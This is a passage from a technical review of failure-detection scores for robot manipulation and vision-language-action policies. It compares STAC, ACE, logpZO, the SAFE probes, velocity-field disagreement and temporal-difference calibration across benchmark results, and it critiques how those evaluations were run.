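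$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i,j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{B^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j) .$$

The function $k$ measures the similarity of two plans, which is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they differ more. The first two terms are the average similarity within each batch, and the last subtracts twice the average similarity between the batches. If both batches come from the same distribution, the result is close to zero, no matter how varied the plans are.

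We can apply this to the obstacle by treating all left plans as identical, all right plans as identical, and the similarity between a left plan and a right plan as 0.

| Old batch | New batch | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Half left, half right | Half left, half right | 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 |
| Half left, half right | All left | 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5 |
| All left | All left | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 |
| All left | All right | 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 |

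While the left and right routes are both open, the score is correctly zero. Comparing single action chunks would give a large gap about half the time, because one chunk could go left and the other right. The score is highest when the policy suddenly switches from left to right.

The second row shows that the score can rise when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose the arm has drifted slightly left and going left is now the only sensible choice. When the policy commits to that route, the score jumps from 0 to 0.5, then returns to 0 at the next step. Römer and colleagues observed this weakness in their tests, where most tasks allowed several good plans. The batches just before and just after a commitment can differ greatly because the policy generated them from different observations.

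STAC, like SAFE-MLP, keeps a running sum, so the jump stays in the alarm signal for the rest of the rollout. Agia uses a sum because it can catch jitter that is only slightly above normal at each step but persists for a long time. Successful calibration rollouts also contain commitments, which raise the threshold. The higher threshold prevents many false alarms, but it can also let more real inconsistency go unnoticed.

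### Disagreement between models

Action chunks sampled from one policy may differ because there are several good actions or because the policy hasn't learned what to do. Researchers call the first aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty, and sampling from one policy doesn't distinguish them. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) try to isolate epistemic uncertainty with velocity-field disagreement (VFD), which uses a small ensemble of flow-matching models trained on the same data.

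Suppose every model in the ensemble has learned to go left in half of its plans and right in the other half. Each model's plans vary a great deal, but the models don't disagree, because they all turn noise into actions in the same way. If instead one model always goes left and another always goes right, neither model's plans vary, but the two models disagree strongly. Such disagreement is more likely in situations the training data didn't cover, because nothing there forces the models to produce the same actions.

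To compute VFD, the monitor gives every model the same starting noise $x_0$. As model $i$ moves from noise to a chunk, the monitor also computes the velocity that each other model $j$ would choose at the same intermediate points. With $M$ models and $N$ denoising steps, the score is

$$\frac{1}{M(M-1)N}\,\mathbb{E}_{x_0}\!\left[\sum_{i\neq j}\sum_{\ell=0}^{N-1}\frac{s_\ell}{1-s_\ell}\,\big\lVert v^{i}(x^{(i)}_\ell)-v^{j}(x^{(i)}_\ell)\big\rVert^2\right] ,$$

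where $s_\ell$ runs from 0 at pure noise towards 1 at the finished chunk, and $x^{(i)}_\ell$ is the point that model $i$ has reached. The expectation is an average over a small batch of starting noises. The weight $s/(1-s)$ makes late disagreements count more. With ten steps, it is 0 at the first step, 1 halfway and 9 at the last.

This weight comes from a derivation in three steps:

1. Epistemic uncertainty is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, between each model's distribution and the distribution for the whole ensemble.
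2. This is no larger than the average KL divergence between pairs of models.
3. For ideal flow-matching models, the KL divergence between two models equals the squared difference between their velocities, weighted by $s/(1-s)$ and added up along the path.

The last step avoids calculating the probability of each chunk, which takes too much computation in high dimensions. The result is approximate for real models because their learned velocities aren't exact and the average covers only a few models.

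Römer, Seeliger and colleagues report that VFD detects failures with an overall accuracy 8 percentage points higher than existing methods. They tested it in simulation and on real robots, with VLAs and a world-action model, which also predicts future observations. An ensemble can still miss a failure if every model in it has learned the same wrong action from the same data, because their outputs will agree.

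### What sampling costs

The original STAC sampled 256 chunks at each planning step. Römer and colleagues also used 256 for two of their five tasks, and 30 or 32 for the other three. Sampling many chunks is practical for small policies, which can generate them in parallel on one graphics processor, but much less practical for large VLAs.

*SAFE* limits its sampling scores to ten chunks. On a single Nvidia RTX 3090, generating ten chunks instead of one slowed pi-0 by a factor of 1.52 and pi-0-FAST by a factor of 2.21, even after optimisation. The paper describes this as too slow for real-time control and tests STAC only in simulation.

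Using fewer samples also makes the scores noisier. If a policy goes left half the time, the share of left plans has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points in a batch of 256 and about 16 points in a batch of ten. With ten samples, STAC can measure a difference between two batches even when the policy hasn't changed, so a poor result at that size doesn't show how well STAC would do with 256.

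| Score | Chunks or actions sampled per planning step | Which policies it works with | What the monitor needs to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy | 1 | Those with action tokens | Token probabilities |
| Temporal consistency error, STAC-Single | 1 | Those with overlapping chunks | Actions |
| Denoising acceleration | 1 | Flow-matching policies | Velocities during denoising |
| Total variance, cluster entropy | 10 in *SAFE* | Those that can sample different actions | Sampled actions |
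| ACE | 30 to 256 | Those that can sample different actions | Planned hand positions |
| STAC | 256 originally, 10 in *SAFE* | Those that can sample different, overlapping chunks | Sampled actions |
| VFD | A small batch from each model | Flow-matching policies | Velocities from several trained models |

The scores that need only actions could monitor a policy on a remote server, although the sampling scores would need the server to return many chunks for each observation. VFD takes the most work to set up because it requires training the extra models. An ensemble of three also needs nine velocity calculations per denoising step for each starting noise, compared with one for a single policy generating a single chunk. A graphics processor can do many of these calculations in parallel.

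## Which scores win on single-task policies without failure data?

Two 2025 comparisons fit all their scores on successful rollouts alone, and a different score does best in each. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, logpZO, which uses only observations, wins most often. In Römer and colleagues' experiments, the best single score on average is action-chunk entropy (ACE), which uses only planned movements. The two groups used different tasks, changes in conditions and rival scores, so both results could be right.

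### Nine scores on four simulated tasks

Xu and colleagues divide their nine scores into learned ones, which require training a network, and post-hoc ones, which don't. Adding the input of each score gives this table:

| Input | Learned | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | logpZO, lopO, NatPN, CFM | PCA-kmeans |
| Observations and actions | RND, DER | None |
| Actions | None | STAC, SPARC |

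NatPN sorts observations into 64 clusters and trains a network that predicts the cluster and estimates its own uncertainty. DER similarly trains a network to predict actions from observations and estimate its uncertainty. CFM learns a flow from observations to noise, as logpZO does, but measures how much the path bends. SPARC measures how smooth the planned movement is, which should reveal jitter.

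The simulated tasks are Square, Can, Transport and Toolhang (the frame assembly). The researchers ran a flow-matching policy on each task 1,000 times under normal conditions and 2,000 times with a camera bump, in which the outside camera jumps up 10 cm just after step 50 (step 15 in Can, the shortest task). The bump lowered the success rate from 98% to 84% on Can, from 85% to 63% on Transport and from 77% to 53% on Toolhang. The researchers set all thresholds using successful rollouts under normal conditions, between 747 and 989 per task, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%.

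With four tasks, two camera conditions and two measures of accuracy, there are 16 comparisons:

| Score | Input | In the top three | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogpZO | Observations | 12 | 10 |
| RND | Observations and actions | 12 | 4 |
| SPARC | Actions | 7 | Not reported |
| STAC | Actions | 6 | 3 |
| PCA-kmeans | Observations | 3 | 0 |

The first places add up to 17 across 16 comparisons, so there was at least one tie. If the nine scores were ranked at random, each would reach the top three in about five comparisons. STAC did so about as often as expected by chance, and PCA-kmeans did so less often. LogpZO and RND did best with a diffusion policy, which the researchers ran far fewer times because it generates actions more slowly.

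Rankings don't show how large the differences between scores were, or how accurate the winners were. Even if we take the best score in each simulated setting, the average accuracy is only about 75%.

The choice of measures also affects the counts. Half of the comparisons use balanced accuracy. The other half use a weighted accuracy,

$$\beta\,\text{TPR} + (1-\beta)\,\text{TNR} ,$$

where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates and $\beta$ is the share of rollouts that succeed. Xu and colleagues describe this as reflecting the true mix of successes and failures, but the weights are the wrong way round for that. On Can under normal conditions, $\beta$ is 0.98, so catching failures makes up 98% of the result even though only 2% of rollouts fail. A monitor that always raised an alarm would get 98%. When a policy is reliable, this measure favours scores that trigger many alarms.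 LogpZO does particularly well on it, while RND does better on balanced accuracy, so some of logpZO's first places may come from the weighting.

### Learned scores against action scores

Xu and colleagues conclude that learned scores beat post-hoc ones. Every learned score in their experiment uses observations, and none uses actions alone, so the experiment can't show that observations work better than actions. Among the three post-hoc scores, the two that use actions reached the top three more often than PCA-kmeans, which uses observations.

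The comparison also put STAC at some disadvantage. The researchers took its settings from an example for a different task in the original work. They left out the vision-language model that accompanies STAC in the original detector, to keep the monitor as close to real time as possible. They also gave STAC its original constant threshold while all the other scores had a time-varying band, which partly explains its slowness.

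On Square under normal conditions, successful rollouts took 151 steps on average, but STAC's average alarm came at step 352. Nearly every successful rollout would have ended long before then, so a simple timer would probably have warned earlier. Learned scores were the fastest in all eight simulated settings. LogpZO was among the three fastest in seven of them and RND in three, though RND's alarms came before the average successful rollout would have finished. PCA-kmeans was among the three fastest in five, but its alarms were often wrong.

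LogpZO's alarms also tend to coincide with visible events. On Square, the score jumps when the nut slips out of the gripper, and on Transport it jumps when the arms drop the hammer. Xu and colleagues add that the learned scores sometimes relied more on simple facts about the robot's state, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images. Those facts may be enough to detect a dropped nut, but relying on them could be a weakness when only the images show the failure.

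### Towels and spills on real robots

The real tasks use two Franka arms. In one task, they fold a red towel twice and push it to the corner of the table. In the other, one arm stands up a fallen cup while the other wipes up the spill with a towel. The researchers made these tasks harder in three ways:

- a person pulled the red towel out of place after the first fold
- the red towel started crumpled, next to a blue spatula that was not in the training data
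- the cleaning towel was green, although the training data contained only white and grey ones.

The hardware tests leave out STAC because it was too slow. In simulation it took 1.45 seconds per planning step, 36 to 44 times as long as logpZO. SPARC was then the only score based on actions alone, so the hardware results provide little evidence about whether embedding-based or action-output scores work better.

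There were 12 hardware comparisons, again counting both measures of accuracy. LogpZO reached the top three in ten and came first in five. PCA-kmeans, which did so badly in simulation, reached the top three in nine and came first in two. RND reached the top three in eight, and CFM came first in three.

These rankings are based on very few failures. Each test set had 20 or 50 rollouts, and in one version of the green-towel test only two of the 20 rollouts failed. Missing one of those two failures lowers balanced accuracy by 25 percentage points. When a test set would have had five or fewer failures, the researchers reshuffled the rollouts so that it included every recorded failure.

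Xu and colleagues set thresholds either from successes under the same changed conditions or from successes under normal conditions only. With normal-condition thresholds, most scores performed worse on unfamiliar starting scenes because of false alarms. The same approach had worked in simulation, even with the camera bump. Xu and colleagues suggest that their real-robot policies were more sensitive to the changes. Even when the robot succeeded with a crumpled or green towel, it was often slow or jerky, and they wonder whether some of those successes should count as failures.

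Setting the threshold under the new conditions avoids the problem, but someone has to know that the conditions have changed and then collect new successes. For the crumpled towel, the researchers used 17 successes, which would take around 28 attempts at the policy's success rate of about 60%.

Even then, the statistical guarantee may not apply. Most of the hardware tests used only 12 to 18 rollouts to set the width of the time-varying band, and guaranteeing a 5% false-alarm rate takes at least 19.

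### Six scores on five other tasks

Römer and colleagues compare three scores that use observations with three that use actions. The observation scores are logpZO, PCA-kmeans and RND on the policy's observation embeddings (RND-OE). The action scores are ACE, STAC and RND on action chunks (RND-A). They designed RND-OE and ACE as the two halves of a combined alarm but also tested each separately.

| Task | Goal | What they changed | Test rollouts | Success rate, normal / changed |
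|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Push two blocks into boxes of the same colour | Block sizes, box positions | 400 | 89% / 57% |
| Stacking | Place a block on the target area | Block sizes, target position | 800 | 60% / 36% |
| PushT | Push a T-shaped object into a set position | Size and proportions of the T | 300 | 40% / 29% |
| Pretzel (real) | Fold a rope into a pretzel shape | Position and twist of the rope | 20 | – / 50% |
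| PushChair (real) | Push a chair under a table | Starting position of the chair | 20 | – / 67% |

The policies for Sorting and Stacking use flow matching, and the other three use diffusion. These policies fail much more often than most of Xu and colleagues' simulated ones. There is also far less data for fitting and calibration, with 50 successes for each simulated task and ten for each real one. The balanced accuracies, averaged over five random seeds, are:

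| Score | Input | Sorting | Stacking | PushT | Pretzel | PushChair | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Actions | 65% | 73% | 71% | 82% | 80% | 74% |
| LogpZO | Observations | 67% | 69% | 55% | 65% | 92% | 69% |
| STAC | Actions | 48% | 66% | 71% | 67% | 88% | 68% |
| RND-OE | Observations | 59% | 70% | 55% | 72% | 80% | 67% |
| RND-A | Actions | 62% | 56% | 55% | 53% | 82% | 62% |
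| PCA-kmeans | Observations | 56% | 75% | 58% | 65% | 50% | 61% |

ACE has the best average, but observation scores win on three of the five tasks. LogpZO wins on Sorting and PushChair, and PCA-kmeans on Stacking. ACE wins on Pretzel and ties with STAC on PushT. ACE's average is high mainly because its worst result is 65%, while every other score falls to 55% or lower on at least one task.

PCA-kmeans comes last overall because of one task, PushChair, where it raised an alarm at the first step of every rollout. All the PushChair tests begin with the chair in an unfamiliar position, so the first image was probably already far from anything in the calibration data. On the three simulated tasks alone, PCA-kmeans averages 63%, just behind logpZO at 64%, while ACE still leads with 70%.

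The real tasks again have little data. Pretzel has ten failures and ten successes, so at a fixed threshold one rollout changes balanced accuracy by 5 points. Averaging over seeds doesn't fix this, because every seed is tested on the same rollouts. The standard deviation across seeds only measures how much the result depends on training. It was 14 points for RND-OE on PushChair and zero on every task for ACE, STAC and PCA-kmeans, but those three methods could still score differently on another 20 rollouts.

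ACE's win in Pretzel is hard to credit to changes the camera can't see at first, because changes in the rope's position, which are visible from the start, caused eight of the ten failures. Twisting the rope caused the other two. The twist changes how the rope bends, and the camera can't pick this up until the robot has put one end down.

### Different scores, different alarm levels

Scores with similar balanced accuracy can trigger alarms at very different rates. These are the averages over the five tasks and the settings for each score, with the sliding window's length in planning steps.

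| Score | Failures caught | False alarms on successes | Average detection time | Window | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | 99% | 76% | 0.09 | 40 | Set at each step |
| ACE | 92% | 44% | 0.25 | 45 | Set at each step |
| RND-OE | 89% | 55% | 0.18 | 1 | Constant |
| LogpZO | 55% | 16% | 0.35 | 15 | Constant |
| STAC | 52% | 17% | 0.42 | 15 | Constant |
| RND-A | 43% | 20% | 0.34 | 2 | Constant |

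ACE catches far more failures than logpZO but triggers almost three times as many false alarms. Part of its 5-point lead in balanced accuracy could come from a better-placed threshold rather than a better score. ACE may be the better choice for a robot that handles fragile objects, while logpZO may be better if a person has to check every alarm in person.

None of the six scores kept false alarms within the intended range of 1% to 10%. Römer and colleagues attribute this to the changed conditions in most of their tests. They also suspect that using separate rollouts for training and calibration would help. The step-by-step thresholds for ACE and PCA-kmeans also had no guarantee.

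The researchers chose the settings in the table using the same rollouts they report results on. For each score, they tried 150 combinations of window length (1 to 50 steps) and threshold type (three kinds), and kept the one with the best timestep-wise accuracy across all five tasks. This measure works like balanced accuracy, except that a caught failure earns less credit the later the alarm comes. Because they did this for every score, the procedure doesn't obviously favour ACE, but it probably makes all of the results look better than they would on new tasks. It also uses the outcomes of failed rollouts, so someone without failure data couldn't choose the settings this way.

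ACE's 45-step window is longer than any rollout in PushT (at most 38 planning steps) or PushChair (at most 22), so on those tasks its score is a running total from the start of the rollout.

### Unfamiliar successes and familiar failures

To check whether the scores measure more than novelty, Römer and colleagues split the rollouts into four groups by whether they succeeded and whether conditions were normal or changed. A useful score should be higher for a failure under normal conditions than for a success under changed ones.

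RND-OE and ACE both passed this test on average. RND-OE separated the two groups better than logpZO and PCA-kmeans, and ACE separated them better than STAC and RND-A. The test covers only the three simulated tasks, because all the real rollouts were under changed conditions. The Sorting task contributes few familiar failures, since the policy failed in only about 11 of its 100 normal rollouts.

ACE, an action score, was the most accurate of the six scores, even though the average gap between failures and successes was generally smaller for the action scores. Römer and colleagues take the smaller gap to mean that failures are harder to detect from a policy's outputs than from its inputs. But the average gap is a poor guide to accuracy because it doesn't show how much the two groups overlap, or on which side of the threshold they fall. PCA-kmeans, for example, had a wide gap and still set off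 alarms on three quarters of the successes.

### Why the rankings differ

LogpZO, STAC and PCA-kmeans appear in both comparisons, but in different forms. LogpZO is far ahead of STAC in Xu and colleagues' simulations and only one point ahead in Römer and colleagues' averages. Xu's group used a running total for STAC, as in the original method, while Römer's group used a window of 15 steps. LogpZO also had much less training data in Römer's tests, at most 50 rollouts. The smaller training sets can't fully explain the narrower gap, though, because logpZO got its best result, 92%, on PushChair, where it trained on only ten rollouts.

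Each group's own score also came first in its own comparison. This is common in machine learning and doesn't require bad faith, because researchers understand their own method best and tend to choose tasks that show why it is needed. But it makes results from other groups more valuable. LogpZO has one such result, from Römer's group, in which it did better on average than the other three existing methods tested. Xu and colleagues did not test ACE.

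Römer's group applied RND to both embeddings and actions, which is the closest thing to a controlled test of the two inputs. The embedding version, RND-OE, averages 67%, and the action version, RND-A, averages 62%. RND-OE does better on Stacking and Pretzel, RND-A does better on Sorting and PushChair, and they tie on PushT. The 5-point difference in averages is weak evidence, since RND-OE's results varied by about 5 points between seeds.

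The difference between ACE and STAC is more informative, because both sample many action chunks from the same policy. Römer and colleagues attribute STAC's weaker results to jumps in its score when the policy commits to one of several good plans. The results on Sorting support this. STAC raised an alarm on 9% of the failures and 14% of the successes, so at that threshold it did slightly worse than chance. ACE detected 76% of the failures, with false alarms on 46% of the successes. ACE also did better on Stacking and Pretzel, which also allow several plans. On PushChair, the only task the paper doesn't describe this way, STAC was ahead by 8 points.

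PushT fits this explanation less well. The robot can approach the T from several directions, but STAC and ACE tie at 71%. STAC caught 49% of the failures with false alarms on only 7% of the successes, while ACE caught 99% with false alarms on 57%. The two scores also differ in their windows and thresholds, and ACE uses only the position of the robot's hand. Neither group varied the number of good plans while holding everything else fixed, which would be necessary to isolate its effect. The explanation is still plausible, and it gives a reason to check how many ways a task can be done before choosing an action score.

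Neither comparison supports a general preference for observation scores or action scores. In Römer's tests, the three observation scores average 66% and the three action scores average 68%. The choice of score within each group matters more, since the best and worst observation scores differ by 8 points and the best and worst action scores differ by 12.

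## Which scores carry over to new tasks in vision-language-action models?

Embedding-based scores lose most of their advantage over action-output scores on tasks that are new to the VLA. Trained probes carry over better on average, though not for every policy. On these tasks, a probe that uses the model's token probabilities does about as well as one that uses its internal features.

In the single-task comparisons, researchers fitted a separate score for each task. This is impractical for a VLA, because people can give it instructions that nobody has collected rollouts for. *SAFE* therefore fits each score on one group of tasks and tests it on another.

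### How the benchmark separates seen and unseen tasks

| Setting | Policy | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks | Rollouts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | OpenVLA, pi-0-FAST and pi-0 | 7 | 3 | 50 for each policy |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot | Open-source reproduction of pi-0 | 3 | 1 | 100 |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX arm | Open-source reproduction of pi-0 | 3 | 1 | 100 |
| Real Franka arm | Pi-0-FAST | 10 | 3 | 60 |

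The researchers picked the unseen tasks at random and repeated the procedure with different picks, three times in simulation and five times on the real robot. They also set aside some rollouts of the seen tasks to test each score on familiar tasks. The SimplerEnv policy has separate weights for each robot, so they fitted scores separately for the two robots and averaged the results. The Franka tasks range from pressing a button to unfolding a cloth, and each has 30 successes and 30 failures.

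In LIBERO-10, the simulator stops when the robot succeeds, but failed rollouts continue until time runs out, so a score that only counted steps would separate successes from failures perfectly. To correct for this, the researchers cut every rollout to the length of the shortest one for that task.

SimplerEnv and Franka rollouts last for a fixed time whether or not the robot succeeds, so they don't need this cut-off. But the score also covers the time after a robot has succeeded. In the researchers' examples, SAFE-MLP's running total stops rising once the task is done. Some of its accuracy in these settings may therefore come from recognising a finished task rather than predicting failure.

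### Results on seen and unseen tasks

These are the ROC-AUC values in percent, with seen tasks before the slash and unseen tasks after it. The token score is the maximum negative log-probability.

| Score | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | Pi-0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | Pi-0, LIBERO-10 | Pi-0 copy, SimplerEnv | Pi-0-FAST, real Franka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Action output** | | | | | |
| Token score | 50 / 54 | 61 / 69 | – | – | 54 / 49 |
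| Total variance | 63 / 65 | 77 / 75 | 77 / 75 | 68 / 68 | – |
| Cluster entropy | 50 / 51 | 80 / 81 | 76 / 72 | 68 / 74 | – |
| STAC | – | 83 / 85 | 47 / 48 | 61 / 62 | – |
| STAC-Single | – | 85 / 81 | 68 / 69 | 69 / 70 | 45 / 38 |
| **Embeddings** | | | | | |
| Mahalanobis distance | 62 / 59 | 94 / 84 | 77 / 74 | 88 / 53 | 76 / 54 |
| Cosine nearest neighbour | 67 / 69 | 92 / 85 | 76 / 70 | 90 / 71 | 80 / 60 |
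| PCA-kmeans | 57 / 55 | 68 / 57 | 65 / 60 | 67 / 61 | 52 / 50 |
| RND | 53 / 47 | 89 / 82 | 72 / 69 | 85 / 66 | 62 / 46 |
| LogpZO | 62 / 53 | 92 / 83 | 77 / 73 | 89 / 75 | 64 / 52 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 70 / 72 | 93 / 84 | 77 / 71 | 89 / 80 | 77 / 59 |
| SAFE-MLP | 73 / 73 | 90 / 80 | 74 / 73 | 90 / 85 | 87 / 64 |

Token scores are mostly near chance. Testing four of them on two simulated policies, with seen and unseen tasks, gives 16 results, and 11 are within 6 points of 50%. The other five range from 58% to 69%. All five come from pi-0-FAST, and four are on unseen tasks. But the 69% result has a standard deviation of 14 points across the three selections of unseen tasks. On the real robot, the highest token-score result is 59%, for maximum entropy on seen tasks.

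On unseen tasks, an action-output score ranks first in two of the four simulated settings: STAC for pi-0-FAST, and gripper variance for pi-0 on LIBERO-10. Both lead the best embedding-based score by less than a point. This result would also be hard to use for choosing a score in advance, because STAC is slightly below chance for pi-0.

### Averages over the same policies

The published averages cover different sets of policies. The average for token scores covers two settings, the STAC averages cover three, and the others cover all four simulated settings. STAC needs overlapping action chunks, so its averages leave out OpenVLA, which is the hardest policy for most of the other scores. Averaging every score over the same three settings makes the comparison fairer:

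| Score | Published, seen | Published, unseen | Same three settings, seen | Same three settings, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 81.4% | 78.0% | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| SAFE-LSTM | 82.3% | 77.0% | 86.3% | 78.6% |
| LogpZO | 79.7% | 71.0% | 85.7% | 77.0% |
| Cosine nearest neighbour | 81.3% | 73.9% | 86.0% | 75.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.3% | 67.4% | 86.4% | 70.3% |
| Cluster entropy | 68.7% | 69.4% | 74.9% | 75.4% |
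| STAC-Single | 74.2% | 73.7% | 74.2% | 73.7% |
| Total variance | 71.3% | 70.8% | 74.2% | 72.5% |
| STAC | 63.5% | 65.1% | 63.5% | 65.1% |

On seen tasks, cosine nearest neighbour scores almost 12 points higher than STAC-Single, compared with 7 in the published averages. On unseen tasks, the gap is less than 2 points. Cluster entropy scores lower than STAC-Single in the published averages, but when both cover the same policies, it scores higher than STAC-Single and matches cosine nearest neighbour on unseen tasks.

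The action-output scores in the table change by less than 2 points between seen and unseen tasks. This makes sense because researchers choose only a setting or two for these scores and don't fit them to particular tasks. Mahalanobis distance, which depends on stored vectors from the seen tasks, drops by 16 points. SAFE-MLP drops by 5 points and has the highest average on unseen tasks.

### How strong is the case for trained probes?

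In the recomputed averages, SAFE-MLP leads logpZO by 2.5 points on unseen tasks, and all of that lead comes from SimplerEnv. SAFE-MLP is 10 points ahead there, level for pi-0 on LIBERO-10, and almost 3 points behind for pi-0-FAST. Results for OpenVLA, which the recomputed averages leave out, give the probes some further support. Both probes reach at least 72% on OpenVLA's unseen tasks, compared with 69% for the best distance score and 65% for total variance.

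SimplerEnv has only one unseen task per robot in each of the three repetitions, so one unusual task can change the average a lot. Mahalanobis distance averages 53% on these tasks with a standard deviation of 32 points. SAFE-MLP's standard deviation is only 8 points, but it also comes from very few tasks.

ROC-AUC may also drop from seen to unseen tasks because a score partly reflects which task the robot is attempting, rather than how the attempt is going. On the WidowX arm, the policy succeeded in 44% of attempts to put a carrot on a plate, 79% of attempts to put a spoon on a towel and 88% of attempts to put an eggplant in a basket. Suppose these are the three seen tasks, and a score depends only on the task and is higher for tasks that fail more often. If the ROC-AUC is calculated over rollouts from all three tasks together, this score would reach 73%. On a single unseen task, it would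 get 50%.

Recognising the task can't explain the drop on the Franka arm, because every task there has as many failures as successes. SAFE-MLP still falls from 87% to 64% on new tasks, and cosine nearest neighbour from 80% to 60%. At least on the real robot, much of what these scores detect about failure is therefore specific to the tasks they were fitted on.

The choice of settings may also exaggerate the embedding-based scores' lead on seen tasks. The researchers chose each score's settings using the same seen-task rollouts on which they reported its results. On SimplerEnv, they could choose from 96 combinations of settings for nearest-neighbour distance but only two for total variance. A score with more possible combinations is more likely to get a good result by luck.

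The biggest problem with *SAFE*'s comparison of the two families is that all the embedding-based scores used labelled failures directly, while the action-output scores used them only to choose settings. The comparison therefore can't show whether the embedding-based scores did better because of the features or the labels. A fairer test would train a probe on action outputs with the same labels, which another group did in 2026.

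### The real robot and the timing of alarms

The Franka results provide less evidence about action-output scores than the simulations do, because the researchers left out every score that needs several samples. Only STAC-Single and the four token scores remain. STAC-Single gets 38% on unseen tasks, which means that successes usually had higher scores than failures, possibly because some failed robots froze in place and a frozen robot's successive plans may agree closely. Reversing the score would give 62%, close to SAFE-MLP's 64%, but the researchers couldn't have known to do this from the seen tasks, where the score was only slightly below chance.

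SAFE-MLP has the best real-robot result on both seen and unseen tasks. On unseen tasks it leads Euclidean nearest neighbour by 4 points, but both have standard deviations of 5 to 6 points. SAFE-LSTM does slightly worse than Euclidean nearest neighbour, so even a network trained with failure labels doesn't always beat a simple distance score.

The researchers also measured how accuracy trades off against speed in the four simulated settings. They varied the target false-alarm rate and recorded the balanced accuracy and average detection time on unseen tasks. The SAFE probes combined high accuracy with early alarms better than the other scores for OpenVLA and on SimplerEnv, and about as well as the best other score in the remaining two settings. OpenVLA and SimplerEnv are also where a SAFE probe has the highest ROC-AUC on unseen tasks.

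To judge whether the alarms came early enough, annotators watched videos of the failed rollouts and marked when they would have taken over from the robot. Some of SAFE-MLP's alarms came before that moment. But the annotators marked some failures only at the end, because the robot seemed to be on the right track and ran out of time. The researchers think these failures are hard for any score to detect and partly explain the low accuracy in some settings.

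### Temporal-difference calibration

In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) train the probes with a method called TDQC. It compares each prediction with the next one and uses the final outcome only at the last step, whereas SAFE-LSTM's training loss compares every prediction with the final outcome.

Let $f(h_t)$ be the predicted probability of success given everything up to step $t$, and let $y$ be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The loss at each step is

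$$\ell_t = \begin{cases} \big(f(h_t)-f(h_{t+1})\big)^2 & t<T \\ \big(f(h_T)-y\big)^2 & t=T . \end{cases}$$

During training, the next prediction comes from an older copy of the network that stays fixed for a while, so the probe's training target doesn't change with every update. The failure score is $1-f(h_t)$.

Suppose the arm approaches a cup from an unusual angle in just one training rollout. It then reaches a normal grasp, but drops the cup later. Of all the training rollouts that reach this grasp, 80% succeed. If we train on the final outcome, the only label for the unusual approach is failure, so the loss pushes its predicted chance of success towards 0. With TDQC, the loss pushes it towards the prediction for the grasp, which is about 80% because it is learned from all the rollouts that reach that grasp.

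The researchers wanted predicted probabilities that match how often the robot succeeds. They measure this with a sequential version of the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the prediction at a given time and the outcome:

$$\text{BS}(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(h_t^i)-y^i\big)^2 .$$

Always predicting a 50% chance of success gives a Brier score of 0.25, and lower is better. The best possible prediction is the actual chance of success given what has happened so far. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, this is called a value function, and temporal-difference training is a standard way to learn it.

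A better Brier score doesn't guarantee a better ROC-AUC, because the Brier score also depends on whether the probabilities are well calibrated. Halving every predicted probability of success would worsen the Brier score of a well-calibrated model but leave its ROC-AUC unchanged, since ROC-AUC depends only on how the rollouts are ranked.

### What changed when researchers retrained the probes

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested the probes on 21 random splits into seen and unseen tasks. They added UniVLA, another VLA that produces action tokens, and rollouts of OpenVLA on a real WidowX arm that the SAFE researchers had published. They also trained a recurrent network similar to SAFE-LSTM on the action-token probabilities. This token probe had the same kind of success and failure labels as the feature probes. The ROC-AUC values on unseen tasks are:

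| Setting | Best untrained token score | Token probe with TDQC | SAFE-LSTM | SAFE-LSTM with TDQC | SAFE-MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 56% | 73% | 69% | 65% | 70% |
| UniVLA, LIBERO-10 | 57% | 70% | 68% | 64% | 64% |
| Pi-0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 63% | 83% | 86% | 85% | 68% |
| Pi-0, LIBERO-10 | – | – | 65% | 83% | 80% |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX | 53% | 73% | 70% | 71% | 83% |
| Pi-0-FAST, real Franka | 50% | 57% | 57% | 68% | 64% |

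With SAFE-LSTM, TDQC raises ROC-AUC by 18 points for pi-0 and 12 points on the Franka arm. It makes little difference for pi-0-FAST on LIBERO-10 or on the WidowX arm, and lowers ROC-AUC by about 4 points for OpenVLA and UniVLA on LIBERO-10. It improves the Brier score more consistently, in five of the six settings, and lowers the average from 0.21 to 0.16.

TDQC doesn't help the feed-forward probe rank rollouts. The original SAFE-MLP score is a running total, not a probability, so the researchers first built a version that outputs probabilities and trained it with cross-entropy. Training that version with TDQC instead lowered ROC-AUC in all six settings, on both seen and unseen tasks, though it improved the Brier score on unseen tasks in five of them. The researchers tuned the TDQC probes by Brier score and the other feature probes by ROC-AUC, which may account for part of the difference.

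The token probe's results suggest that token scores did so badly in *SAFE* largely because they weren't trained on failure labels. For OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, the best untrained token score gets 56% on unseen tasks, while the probe gets 73%. Almost none of this improvement comes from TDQC, because the same kind of network trained with ordinary cross-entropy gets 72%. TDQC matters much more for UniVLA, where cross-entropy gets only 54%.

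Internal features lose their average advantage on new tasks once both kinds of probe have labels. Over the five settings with action tokens, the token probe averages 71% on unseen tasks, compared with 70% for SAFE-LSTM and SAFE-MLP and 71% for SAFE-LSTM with TDQC. On the two real robots, however, the best feature probes beat the token probe by 10 to 11 points. The token probe's score drops by an average of 4 points from seen to unseen tasks, compared with 7 for SAFE-LSTM and 9 for SAFE-MLP.

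This comparison covers only token probabilities. The researchers didn't train probes on the spread among sampled chunks or the overlap between plans. Without training, both were much stronger than token scores.

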